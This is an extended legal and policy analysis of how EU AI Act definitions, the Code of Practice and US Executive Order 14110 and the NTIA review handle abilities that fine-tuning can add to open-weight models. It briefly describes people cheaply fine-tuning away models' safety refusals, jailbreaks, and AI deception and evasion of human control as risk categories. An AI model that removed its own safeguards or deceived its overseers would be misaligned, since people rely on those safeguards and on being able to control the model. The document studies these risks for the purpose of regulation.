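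OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. OpenAI requires stronger precautions at that level. The company wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in that conclusion. But few outsiders could have matched its methods, and it could have skipped the testing.

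Wallace and colleagues used a large budget but gained little compared with s1. They had not expected dramatic changes, because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning before release. The Qwen model behind s1 had not yet learned to reason at length, so a thousand examples made a large difference. The same training would presumably do much less for a model that had already learned this. Even when two developers use the same compute, the one who releases a less finished model leaves more for others to add.

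OpenAI had also cut several biology pretraining datasets to about half their usual size. This had no clear effect. A comparable OpenAI model without the cut did about equally well on biology. The *Deep Ignorance* experiment used a much stronger measure, removing nearly all the material on a subject.

The estimate describes what one expert team could do in mid-2025. Newer methods and teacher models may get more ability out of the same weights, as the second version of s1 did with its Qwen model.

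### Does fine-tuning create abilities or bring them out?

A common objection is that fine-tuning adds nothing of substance, because pretraining has already put the ability there. Muennighoff and colleagues take this view of their own result. They suggest that the Qwen model had seen a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, and that a thousand examples merely activated it. The errors in the training set support this view, since a grader judged only 53.6% of the worked solutions to be correct. Examples with that many errors would be a poor way to teach new mathematics, but they could still show a model how to work through a long problem.

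Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek also found that reinforcement learning improved models only when the starting model was good enough. In early attempts with two smaller models, they saw no real improvement on AIME, and the answers became longer and more repetitive. The filtered models' resistance to training in *Deep Ignorance* is consistent with this, since they had little ability for training to bring out.

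Other results fit the objection less well. If the original model already had the ability, letting it try many times might be expected to reveal it. Muennighoff and colleagues let the original Qwen model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but it still could not match s1. The distilled version also did much better than the one trained by reinforcement learning alone, which suggests that a teacher model's examples supply something the student model would not easily learn by itself.

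Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning even if the model wasn't trained on other models' reasoning from the web, although it still has to produce some correct solutions for the training to strengthen. Guo and colleagues tested this with an older Qwen maths model, released in August 2024, before the first of the new reasoning models. Reinforcement learning brought it to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-following version.

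"Ability" may include both knowledge, which a model picks up from vast amounts of text, and ways of working, such as checking a result or trying a second approach, which a model can apparently learn from very little. DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model, and V3, an ordinary chat model, from the same base. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a maths test, where V3 scored 39.2%, but on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the scores were much closer, at 30.1% and 24.9%. If so, a little training can add an ability when the model already has the knowledge it requires, but supplying missing knowledge takes much more.

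The answer affects who should be responsible. If fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already had, the elicited reading of Article 3(63) would count that ability. The provider might object that nobody could have found it at release if the teacher needed to bring it out did not yet exist. That is a reason to consider what the provider could reasonably have known, but it does not make the model less capable.

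If fine-tuning creates the ability, it makes more sense to attribute that ability to whoever did the fine-tuning. But then the one-third criterion is too high, because it would exempt nearly everyone who creates an ability this way. The distilled DeepSeek models, for example, used at most about a five-hundredth of the threshold compute.

A mixed answer seems to fit the evidence best, and it would make the content of the pretraining data more important than either the Act or the guidelines do. Recital 98 refers to a large amount of data but not to its content. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same number of tokens, using about 2.3×10^22 FLOP each. Every test based on compute must treat them alike, although people could draw out of one an ability that they could hardly add to the other. A definition based partly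 on training data would separate them. It would also classify heavily narrowed general models as general, because narrowing leaves intact most of what they learned in pretraining.

### Two runs of the same recipe can differ

Each of these results comes from a handful of training runs, sometimes only one. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) show in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* how misleading so few runs can be. They fine-tuned nine language models to spot false answers to questions, using four amounts of training data, and ran each of the 36 set-ups 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs. Within a set-up, they changed only the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the examples.

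In one set-up, most of the 59 training runs produced a model with an accuracy of about 97%, but 12 produced models below 70%, several of them close to guessing. The average was 88%, but almost no run produced a model with that accuracy. Success on one task was also a poor guide to success on a related one. A set-up that never failed in 59 runs on questions and answers failed in 20 of 29 runs when Choi and colleagues applied it to dialogue. Developers rarely publish how much results vary between runs. Of 300 fine-tuned models on the download site Hugging Face, only three came with results from more than one training run, and none came with a failure rate.

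Several of the models in that study are small and old, and spotting false answers is a narrower skill than competition mathematics. Scores on the reasoning tests are also noisy. Muennighoff and colleagues found that rerunning the same model with the same settings can change its score noticeably, and a single AIME question is worth 3.3 points. Their paper also gives two AIME 2024 scores for the distilled 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 72.6% in one table and 58.3% in another. A gap of a few points between two fine-tuned models therefore means little, though the largest gains are too big for noise to explain.

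For a legal test of what fine-tuning can add, failures and successes do not carry equal weight. Someone who wants an ability can train several times and keep the best model. If a single run succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In the dialogue example, 9 of 29 runs succeeded, so p is about 0.31, and five attempts would give about an 84% chance of at least one success. At s1's prices, five attempts cost perhaps a few hundred dollars. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model once and sees no improvement could easily be wrong to conclude that the ability is out of reach. One clear success, confirmed on fresh questions, is enough to show that the model can reach it.

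## Who must answer for abilities that others add?

People who fine-tune a model rarely use enough compute to become its provider under the one-third criterion, so if EU law makes anyone responsible for the abilities they add, it will usually be the company that developed the original model. Most of these companies have no such duty, because they can meet their obligations on documentation, copyright and training data without considering what others could train the model to do. Only Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to models with systemic risk, requires more.

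### How a model enters the stricter tier

Under Article 51, a model can enter the systemic-risk tier in two ways. It qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. When deciding, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII.

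The word "recorded" refers to the abilities of the leading models, which are the standard of comparison. It does not require that the abilities of the model compared with them be measured, and the definition does not specify how to assess that model. When a provider argues that its model falls short of the leaders, the European Commission accepts forecasts of benchmark results as well as actual ones, and advises the provider to describe its data, training methods and expected use of tools. The Commission therefore considers abilities that nobody has observed yet, but these are abilities that the provider expects from its own training. The Commission does not mention abilities that outsiders might add.

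Annex XIII comes closer to covering reachable abilities. Its criteria include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute and the number of business users. They also include evaluations of the model's capabilities, which should consider how many tasks it can do without additional training and its "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". The contrast suggests that adaptability covers at least some abilities that need further training. Annex XIII therefore includes a criterion that Article 3(63) leaves out. But the Commission can only designate a model that is already general-purpose, so a specialist model outside the definition cannot enter the tier, however adaptable it is.

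The standard for "high-impact capabilities" also changes over time. The Commission expects it to rise as the leading models improve, and compares a model with the leaders at the time of notification. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* argues for a fairly stable level instead, because a model does not become less risky when someone releases a better one. Reachable abilities strengthen this argument, because people can get more out of an old open-weight model as stronger teacher models appear, so its risk may grow even while it falls behind the leaders. The Commission can partly address this, since it can still designate a model under Annex XIII after accepting that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

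### What the Code of Practice counts

Providers in the stricter tier can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines "model elicitation" as work that enhances a model's capabilities so that testers can measure the full range that "can likely be attained". This is broader than the usual meaning of elicitation, because it seems to include abilities that fine-tuning adds as well as existing ones that it brings out.

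Appendix 3.2 of the chapter lists fine-tuning among the methods for evaluating a model, along with better prompts, tools and more computing power at run time. It also requires the provider to at least match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" in its risk scenarios. For example, if a criminal group planning cyberattacks could download the weights and spend $50,000 on fine-tuning, the provider would have to do at least as well in its own tests. If the group could only send prompts through an interface, the provider could presumably do less. The same weights may therefore need harder tests when a company releases them openly, although the definition of a general-purpose model applies regardless of how the model reaches the market.

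Providers write these scenarios themselves under Measure 2.2, and the Code does not specify how much money or skill a misuse actor has. By contrast, its glossary describes outside attackers on a company's security as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. OpenAI assumed a well-funded adversary when it tested gpt-oss, but another provider could assume a much weaker one. The AI Office would at least be able to see this, because Measure 7.3 requires the provider to report how it elicited the model and to compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when the model is fully elicited.

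Appendix 3.4 entitles the people who run the tests to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and suggests that 20 business days are enough to test for most systemic risks. Appendix 3.5 normally requires independent evaluators as well.

Even a very good test cannot use a teacher model that does not exist yet. DeepSeek R1, for example, did not exist when Qwen released the weights behind s1. Measure 4.1 deals with this problem by requiring providers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out everything it could do, and for safeguards that other people might get around. The Code does not set the size of the margin, so each provider has to choose and justify its own.

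The Code therefore covers reachable abilities more clearly than any part of the Act does, but it does so to assess particular dangers, mainly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over a model. A provider does not have to find out whether fine-tuning would make its model better at law or chemistry in general.

### When the weights are public

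Measure 5.1 requires providers to make safeguards "sufficiently robust" against attacks such as fine-tuning and to take their release strategy into account. Appendix 3.3 requires them to test the safeguards under such attacks. This standard is demanding for open-weight models, because users can often remove trained refusals with a little more training. Samwald and colleagues list two measures that may work better. One is filtering the training data, which made models fairly resistant to fine-tuning in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. The other is staged access, with the weights withheld at first.

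After release, providers must keep looking for new information. Measure 3.5 suggests monitoring software repositories, public forums and leaderboards, where people often share fine-tuned models and their results. Measure 9.1 requires providers to make it easier for downstream modifiers to report serious incidents. Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its risk report if new evidence seriously undermines its earlier conclusion, for example because evaluation methods have improved. A cheap recipe like s1's could well count as such evidence, even if the provider has not changed the model.

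It is less clear what the provider could then do. Measure 4.2 mentions restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, which works when the model runs on the provider's own computers but not once people have downloaded it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes the Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the market, which has the same limit. Most of these measures therefore have little effect once the weights are released.

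The security duties in Commitment 6, which protect models from theft, end when the provider makes the weights public, since there is no longer anything to steal. They also do not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This exemption could leave out reachable abilities, because a model that is currently weaker than an open one may still be a better starting point for fine-tuning.

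### Which modifications can a provider foresee?

The European Commission claims that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will affect systemic risk. This is plausible, because someone who adds that much training can use a great deal of data that the original provider never saw.

But the size of a training run is a poor guide to how predictable its results are. Developers can often forecast how more training on ordinary text will affect a model's scores, and the Commission accepts such forecasts as evidence when a provider contests its classification. A short run on unusual data can be harder to predict. Hacker and Holweg point to "emergent misalignment", in which a small amount of fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly.

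Other small modifications are easy to foresee, such as the removal of safeguards once the weights are public. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects", for example on public health and security. The original provider should therefore consider such modifications in its risk assessment, whatever their size.

This still leaves a gap. The original provider considers possible modifications in advance, but nobody has to test the model that a small modification produces. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that uses hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk. If only original providers had duties, the organisation would not have to assess the result, and neither would the original provider, which had no part in the fine-tuning. Hacker and Holweg conclude that a modifier should become a provider even after a small fine-tuning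 run if a brief review of the likely consequences reveals a major risk. The Commission's guidelines do not require such a review.

According to Hacker and Holweg, the draft guidelines would also have given a modifier the systemic-risk duties if its training first brought the combined compute above 10^25 FLOP. The final version has no such rule.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover some of what remains, but for the uses listed in Annex III they do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament explains that the AI Office has sole responsibility for a system when the same company or group develops both the system and its general-purpose model, so national authorities would presumably supervise most companies that build a product on someone else's model.

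### What the open-source exemption lifts

The open-source exemption frees providers from the duties to document a model and, if they are outside the EU, from the duty to appoint a representative there. They must still meet the duties on copyright and training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the provider of a leading open-weight model has the same duties as a closed competitor.

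To qualify, a model must have published weights and a licence that lets anyone use, alter and share it without payment. The Commission would reject a licence that allowed only research, or that required large companies to obtain a separate permit. It accepts reasonable checks on who downloads the model, and proportionate bans on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights.

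A company that prohibited fine-tuning in its licence would lose the exemption for open models, because people must be free to modify the model. The law therefore slightly rewards providers who make new abilities easier to reach. The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and are already transparent. This argument has some merit, since an outsider with the weights can find out what a model is able to learn, which ordinary documentation would not reveal. But nobody is obliged to investigate this for models below the systemic-risk tier.

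### Three places to put the duty

Williams and two colleagues compare three ways lawmakers could address this gap. Lawmakers could place duties on downstream developers, place duties on the original developer, or add no new regulation and rely on liability law and voluntary guidance. Their term "downstream developer" is broader than "downstream modifier", because it includes people who build software around a model to extend what it can do. One of the colleagues, Markus Anderljung, was also a vice-chair of a working group for the Code of Practice.

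Duties on downstream developers would let a regulator act directly against whoever increased the risk. The regulator could require these developers to register, test the modified model, restore its safeguards or report incidents. Those who work with open weights may be better able to meet these requirements than customers who fine-tune through an interface, because they can examine the whole model. Supervising downstream developers would be difficult because there are so many of them. The download site Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

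Duties on original developers would apply to far fewer companies, most of them with more money and expertise. Hacker and Holweg make a similar point when they argue that models which only write code should count as general-purpose. It is usually cheapest for the original developer to prevent harm, because one company can act instead of a thousand. But if that developer fails to prevent it, the regulator may have no power over the person who made the dangerous change. Williams and colleagues also describe a loophole in which a developer sets up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on data that the parent company is not allowed to use.

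Many of the duties they consider would be impractical for open models. The table applies this point to six of them.

| Duty on the original developer | Model behind an interface | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Test likely modifications before release | Possible | Possible |
| Leave a margin for later modifications | Possible | Possible |
| Check who wants to fine-tune the model | Possible | Only at the original download |
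| Monitor fine-tuning for dangerous data | Possible | Not possible |
| Limit the compute used for fine-tuning | Possible | Not possible |
| Forbid risky modifications in the licence | Possible; the developer can cut off access | Possible, but hard to enforce |

The two duties that work equally well for both kinds of model are the ones at the centre of the Code of Practice.

Liability law does not require lawmakers to predict every danger. A court can decide after an accident whether someone took reasonable care, and people who cause no harm face few costs. Voluntary guidance is quick to introduce and easy to revise. But victims may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model, courts develop new rules slowly, and many small developers may never read the guidance. When a model's weights are open, the person who modified it may also be anonymous, live abroad or have no money to pay damages.

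Williams and colleagues recommend combining the three in stages. Governments should issue guidance now for both original and downstream developers. Any regulation of original developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. Governments should then watch for harm from modified models and prepare narrow duties for downstream developers in case the other measures are not enough.

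They sketch a test for those narrow duties. It would apply only if the law already covered the original model. A downstream developer would then have duties if it knowingly and significantly weakened the safeguards, or if there was another reason to believe the change could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the original developer, a large gain in ability in a dangerous field, or heavy use of compute. The downstream developer would have to register and show that the risk was still acceptable.

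This would cover many small modifications that the one-third criterion misses. It would not cover specialist models outside the law, because the first condition excludes them. Williams and colleagues chose that condition because they want to reinforce the existing rules, not extend them to more models.

### Testing the model before and after

Hacker and Holweg would divide the testing between the two developers. The original provider would test the base model with standard benchmarks and publish the results. The modifier would test its own version for the intended use, run the same tests on both models, and compare the results.

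In one of their examples, a company turns a general model into a chatbot that assesses applicants for car insurance, and the chatbot discriminates against some of them. If the original model also discriminates, its provider is responsible. If only the modified version discriminates, the cause must lie in the modification, for instance in the company's past insurance data. If the original model and the modification both contributed to the harm, the provider and the company may both be liable.

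Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary store of original models so that such comparisons are still possible years later. A provider that had not submitted its model could face a legal presumption that the fault was already in the original, which it could rebut with documents or by letting a neutral expert examine the model. Lawmakers would have to create that presumption. The store is hardly needed for open-weight models, because anyone who kept a copy of the original can run the test.

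The comparison works well for a fault like discrimination but less well for a reachable ability. Suppose a model contains detailed knowledge of how to attack computer networks, and its developer has trained it to refuse questions about such attacks. Someone then removes the refusals with a short training run. The base model passes the test and the modified one fails, so the modifier appears to be the only cause, although the knowledge came from the original developer. A fairer test would also use fine-tuning to measure what the base model could already do, as Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires. Hacker and Holweg do accept that a provider can be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration or misuse.

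### Who pays for the damage?

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models do not apply to liability. Someone who stays far below the one-third threshold may therefore have no duties as a provider but still have to pay compensation.

The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in late 2024, and member states have until December 2026 to put it into national law. The revised directive explicitly covers software, including AI. Hacker and Holweg explain that, under Article 8(2), a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available also counts as a manufacturer. That person is liable only for defects connected with the modified part. The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case when a product is technically complex.

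Its scope is fairly narrow. It covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data, but not discrimination or damage to someone's reputation. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably protects many hobbyists who share fine-tuned models.

The meaning of "substantial modification" is uncertain. Hacker and Holweg argue that courts should use the AI Act's concept, so that anyone who becomes a new provider also becomes a new manufacturer. This would be simpler for companies, but the Act defines the term only for high-risk systems, and a court might reject the analogy needed to extend it to models. The result would also depend heavily on the test for becoming a provider. If courts adopted the one-third criterion, almost nobody who fine-tunes a model would count as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg's own test avoids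 this because it includes likely consequences as well as compute.

National tort law covers many of the other harms. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions if it failed to act after learning about them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to treat language models similarly and to consider what each company could reasonably have done with the control it had. A firm that hosts a fine-tuned model can block a harmful answer after a complaint. The developer of the original open weights can correct future releases but not the firm's copy, so courts would have more reason to examine the developer's precautions before release.

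Victims usually have to prove fault under national law, which is hard when several companies have worked on the same model. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped them, but later withdrew it.

### Would wider duties deter useful work?

Most people who fine-tune models do it for ordinary purposes, such as adapting a model to medicine or a particular company's documents. Original developers often lack the time or specialist knowledge to do this. Williams and colleagues warn that duties on everyone who modifies a model would burden small firms most, and that some of these firms might leave the market or ignore the rules. Large companies would then face less competition.

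The costs could easily be disproportionate. Evaluating the Weibo team's retrained maths model to the standard in the Code of Practice, with qualified specialists working for weeks on each risk, would probably have cost more than the training. A volunteer who shares a model for free would have even less reason to do such an evaluation.

Hacker and Holweg reply that duties can vary with the risk. Small firms that adapt existing models could carry out a short review of who might be harmed, follow an established code of conduct and document their work with templates. Hacker and Holweg would not reduce liability for small firms, because the size of a company does not change the harm to the victim.

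Placing the duties on original developers would spare small firms the paperwork but could still deter them. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer who must answer for every modification may forbid fine-tuning or monitor its customers closely. It might also withhold the weights. A duty limited to reasonable tests and precautions before release would create less of this pressure than liability for whatever other people later do.

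There is little evidence on either side. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of a modified model causing concrete harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification was responsible. They also list the economic effects of regulating downstream developers as a question for further research.

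## Did the US definition and its review of open-weight models count reachable abilities?

Unlike the EU definition of a general-purpose AI model, a US definition from the same period mentioned modification. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government. A model could qualify because of what it already did or because someone could easily modify it to do something dangerous. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

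### Five conditions, one of them about modification

The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), sets five conditions for a dual-use foundation model:

- its training data are broad;
- it "generally uses self-supervision";
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety.

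The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

All five conditions had to apply, and the words about modification belong only to the last one. The order used adaptability to judge a model's danger, so it covered a broad model that someone could easily make dangerous, but not a narrow model that someone could easily make broad. The dispute over the EU definition is instead about whether adaptability can help to make a model general. Qwen's smallest maths model would have been excluded anyway, because it has only about 1.5 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model behind s1 was probably large and broad enough, but skill at competition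 mathematics is not a serious risk to security.

Models meet the definition even if their developers supply them with technical safeguards against the dangerous uses. A developer that had trained its model to refuse questions about weapons could not argue that the model lacked the ability to answer them.

The safeguards clause covers abilities that a model has but its safeguards block, much as the elicited reading of the EU definition does. The words about modification also cover abilities that somebody would have to add. The US order stated both results, whereas in the EU a lawyer has to argue for either one from words such as "capable".

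### What counts as easy?

The order does not define "easily" or limit the money, time, skill or data that a modification may require. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, later reviewed open-weight models under the same order. The glossary in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) repeats the order's wording without adding a limit.

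Some modifications would be easy by any interpretation. NTIA cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, while keeping its performance. But few people would call it easy to match OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, which assumed a budget of at least a million dollars.

The s1 recipe is harder to classify. It took the first team a lot of work but was easy for everyone who reused its data, and it became more effective once a better teacher model existed. If "could be easily modified" refers to the day of release, a developer has to consider only the methods and teachers available then. If it refers to any later date, a model could come to meet the definition without being changed.

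"Modified" is vague too. It surely includes fine-tuning, but it might also include connecting a model to a search tool. That question would matter for the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, which largely resisted fine-tuning but could use the information removed from their training data when a prompt supplied it.

### Dangerous specialists and the reporting thresholds

Because the definition required breadth and size, a dangerous specialist model could fall outside it. NTIA's main example is Evo, a biological design tool that works with DNA, RNA and proteins. NTIA thought Evo seemed to fit most of the definition, but it has only about 7 billion parameters. Some other biological design tools have a few hundred million. NTIA argued that the government should discuss sufficiently capable biological design tools of any size alongside dual-use foundation models.

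Evo also shows how quickly others can extend a specialist model's abilities. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that, less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. The center concluded that when weights are public, a developer's decision to leave out dangerous abilities is "far from final". The example does not show that the fine-tuned model was dangerous.

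The order dealt with some specialist models differently, through its duty to report, which applied to companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models. Until the Secretary of Commerce set the technical conditions for this duty, it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Because these rules applied to "any model", companies would apparently have had to report a biology model above the lower threshold even if it was too small or too narrow to meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model.

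The European Commission also uses 10^23 FLOP, but with nearly the opposite result for biology models, since a model that generates only DNA sequences would presumably fail its compute criterion. The results differ because the Commission used the number to identify general models, while the White House used it to identify dangerous ones.

The lower threshold of 10^23 operations would still have excluded many small tools. By the standard approximation, a model with 7 billion parameters reaches that threshold after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens, while one with 300 million parameters would need about 56 trillion.

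For general models, the 10^26 threshold made the definition's words about modification less important. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example could well have met the definition if someone could easily make it dangerous. But its training used only about a sixteenth of the threshold amount of compute, so its developer would have had nothing to report. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold had to report even if the model was hard to modify.

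The interim rules do not mention fine-tuning, and it is unclear how they would have treated someone who fine-tuned another company's model. If only the new training counted, almost no fine-tuner would have reached either threshold. If the original training counted as well, anyone who fine-tuned a model trained with more than 10^26 operations might have had to report. A general language model fine-tuned on DNA sequences would probably have been subject to the higher threshold in either case, if "primarily" refers to all its training data.

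Companies that did have to report would have described their training plans, their security measures, who held the weights and how the model performed in red-team tests, which deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Elsewhere, the Federal Register text comes closer to addressing what a model might later be able to do. It directed the Department of Energy to build tools for assessing "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities, including nuclear, chemical and biological threats. It also commissioned a National Academies study on biosecurity that was to cover generative models trained on biological data.

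### NTIA's question and its method

Section 4.6 of the order required the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NTIA, to consult the public on dual-use foundation models with widely available weights, report on their risks and benefits, and recommend a policy. NTIA received 332 comments and published its report in July 2024.

NTIA read "tens of billions of parameters" as excluding models with fewer than 10 billion. It accepted that this left out many capable open-weight models and that size is a poor guide to performance. For instance, Llama 3 8B outperformed Llama 2 70B on a number of tests, but only Llama 2 70B was large enough for the definition.

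NTIA judged open-weight models by marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing the weights adds beyond the risk from closed models and other technology. It judged benefits the same way. A risk has to pass three comparisons. NTIA does not say how these comparisons apply to reachable abilities, but the last column of the table suggests how they would.

| NTIA's comparison | What it excludes | When a reachable ability would count |
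|---|---|---|
| With closed dual-use foundation models | Risks that closed models pose equally | People could not add or unlock it as easily through an interface |
| With other technology and other AI models | Risks that search engines or smaller models pose equally | People could not get the same help from those |
| With open-weight models already released | Risks that already exist and that nobody can recall | People could not train an older open-weight model to do it |

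NTIA considers the comparison with existing open-weight models most relevant to policies that would restrict weights, since models people have already downloaded cannot be recalled.

Under this method, a strong ability that a model can reach through fine-tuning can count for very little. Suppose an older open-weight model scores 30 on a test of hacking and a new one scores 40. With cheap fine-tuning, people can raise the older model to 58 and the new one to 60. Fine-tuning adds 20 points to the new model, but releasing its weights adds only 2 points to what people could already reach. Comparing the two models as released would give a difference of 10, which overstates the increase. The same comparison could understate the increase if the new model responded much better to training than the old one.

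A fair comparison would therefore fine-tune both models with similar effort. NTIA does not say whether its baseline is existing models as released or what people can make from them. The difference matters a good deal for models that are easy to train further.

Because the baseline moves, every new release can pass the test if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, even as the total risk keeps rising. NTIA partly anticipates this when it warns that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one. But it does not explain how to apply that warning when the marginal risk is close to zero.

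### Where fine-tuning counts as a risk and as a benefit

NTIA lists the freedom to customise a model beyond its developer's original scope as the first consequence of releasing its weights. It expects the gap in cost between customising a model and training one to keep growing. It also accepts that people can jailbreak closed models (get round their safeguards with prompts) or fine-tune them through an interface. However, a company that controls access can inspect the training data or mix in examples that preserve safe behaviour. These protections do not work reliably once people have the weights.

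On public safety, NTIA counts both the removal of safeguards and the addition of new abilities. It warns that malicious users could take a model's existing abilities and "augment them to create more dangerous systems". In biology and chemistry, they could fine-tune language models on specialised data. In cybersecurity, NTIA thinks fine-tuning would most help groups that attack often enough to have good training data and places to practise.

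NTIA did not determine the size of the marginal risk in any of these fields. It was unclear how much more an open model could tell people about weapons than a closed model or a search engine could, and making a weapon also requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA listed the difference between jailbreaking future closed models and augmenting open ones as a subject for further research.

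NTIA was much more definite about sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. To make such images of someone, a person only has to fine-tune an open image model on a set of pictures, and NTIA concluded that the volume and speed of production had increased the marginal risk compared with both closed models and older technology. But the models people used were too small to meet the definition. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of NTIA's examples, has 860 million parameters, and NTIA knew of no open-weight image generator with more than 10 billion.

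This is in tension with NTIA's own method, which does not count a risk as marginal if smaller models pose it equally. NTIA explains that it was extrapolating from smaller models to larger ones. Still, the clearest harm in the report came from fairly specialised models, often after fine-tuning, and a rule limited to dual-use foundation models would not have covered those models.

NTIA mentions fine-tuning just as often among the benefits. Companies can adapt a model to their own products without sending sensitive data to its developer, which NTIA thought would matter particularly in healthcare and education. Researchers can adapt models to unusual datasets, and communities too small to interest a large AI company can build their own versions. NTIA also points to cybersecurity models made by fine-tuning open ones.

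Customisation can also improve safety. In NTIA's example, someone who fine-tunes a general model into an online therapy chatbot can add filters for harmful mental-health content. The original developer might never have thought of these filters, because it could not foresee every use. The benefits and risks both arise because other people can make a model do things its developer did not plan, so any rule that makes this harder will also prevent some of the benefits.

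### What the public told NTIA

Commenters largely agreed on using marginal risk but disagreed about what followed from it. The software company Databricks argued that the benefits of open models substantially outweighed the marginal risks, so developers should be allowed to release even the most advanced weights. GitHub, the code-sharing platform, thought the available evidence did not justify government restrictions. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, pointed out that open weights let many more people work on model safety, and the Center for Democracy & Technology made a similar case for research on security and interpretability. Several groups also argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech, although NTIA cites a legal scholar who disagrees.

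The Partnership on AI, by contrast, emphasised that nobody can reverse the release of weights or easily monitor their use afterwards. Anthony Barrett recommended that developers start with restricted access and publish weights only after enough time had passed without substantial harm. Despite its warning about Evo, the Johns Hopkins center did not want immediate export controls, but it thought the risks from open models with biological capabilities were grave enough for the government to prepare them.

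Johns Hopkins also said it knew of no published study of how much tools such as Evo would help someone design a biological weapon, and the small studies of language models had not tested versions deliberately trained on relevant data such as virology papers. GitHub and others were right that there was little evidence of marginal risk, but part of the reason was that hardly anyone had fine-tuned a model to look for it, at least in biology.

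### Three options and a decision to wait

NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the release of model weights, monitor open-weight models and prepare to act, or accept and perhaps promote openness.

Restrictions could range from a ban on publishing certain weights to licences or staged release. They might keep models trained on biological data away from malicious users and slow rival countries. But they would make models harder to examine, hinder safety research and perhaps push talent abroad. They would also achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Promoting openness would help small firms and academics but leave the government less able to understand or respond to new dangers.

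NTIA chose monitoring. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits.

This is a reasonable response to limited evidence, but it suits reachable abilities less well than it does most risks. NTIA acknowledged that evidence for restricting a model might appear only after its release, when it would be too late to withdraw the weights. The delay can be even longer for abilities that come from fine-tuning, because a better teacher model may appear only later, as one did for s1.

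NTIA addressed the delay by using "leading indicators" of abilities that open-weight models did not yet have. The main indicator was the performance of the best closed models, because open models tended to catch up. NTIA called the time lag between them the "policymaking runway". Commenters' estimates of it ranged from about six months to a year and a half, while Meta thought no general estimate was possible.

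These indicators predict what the next open models will do, not what people could train current ones to do. The two overlap, since people can use a strong closed model to train an open one, which helps open models catch up sooner. But a regulator who watched only the scores of newly released models would miss an ability that someone had added to an old one.

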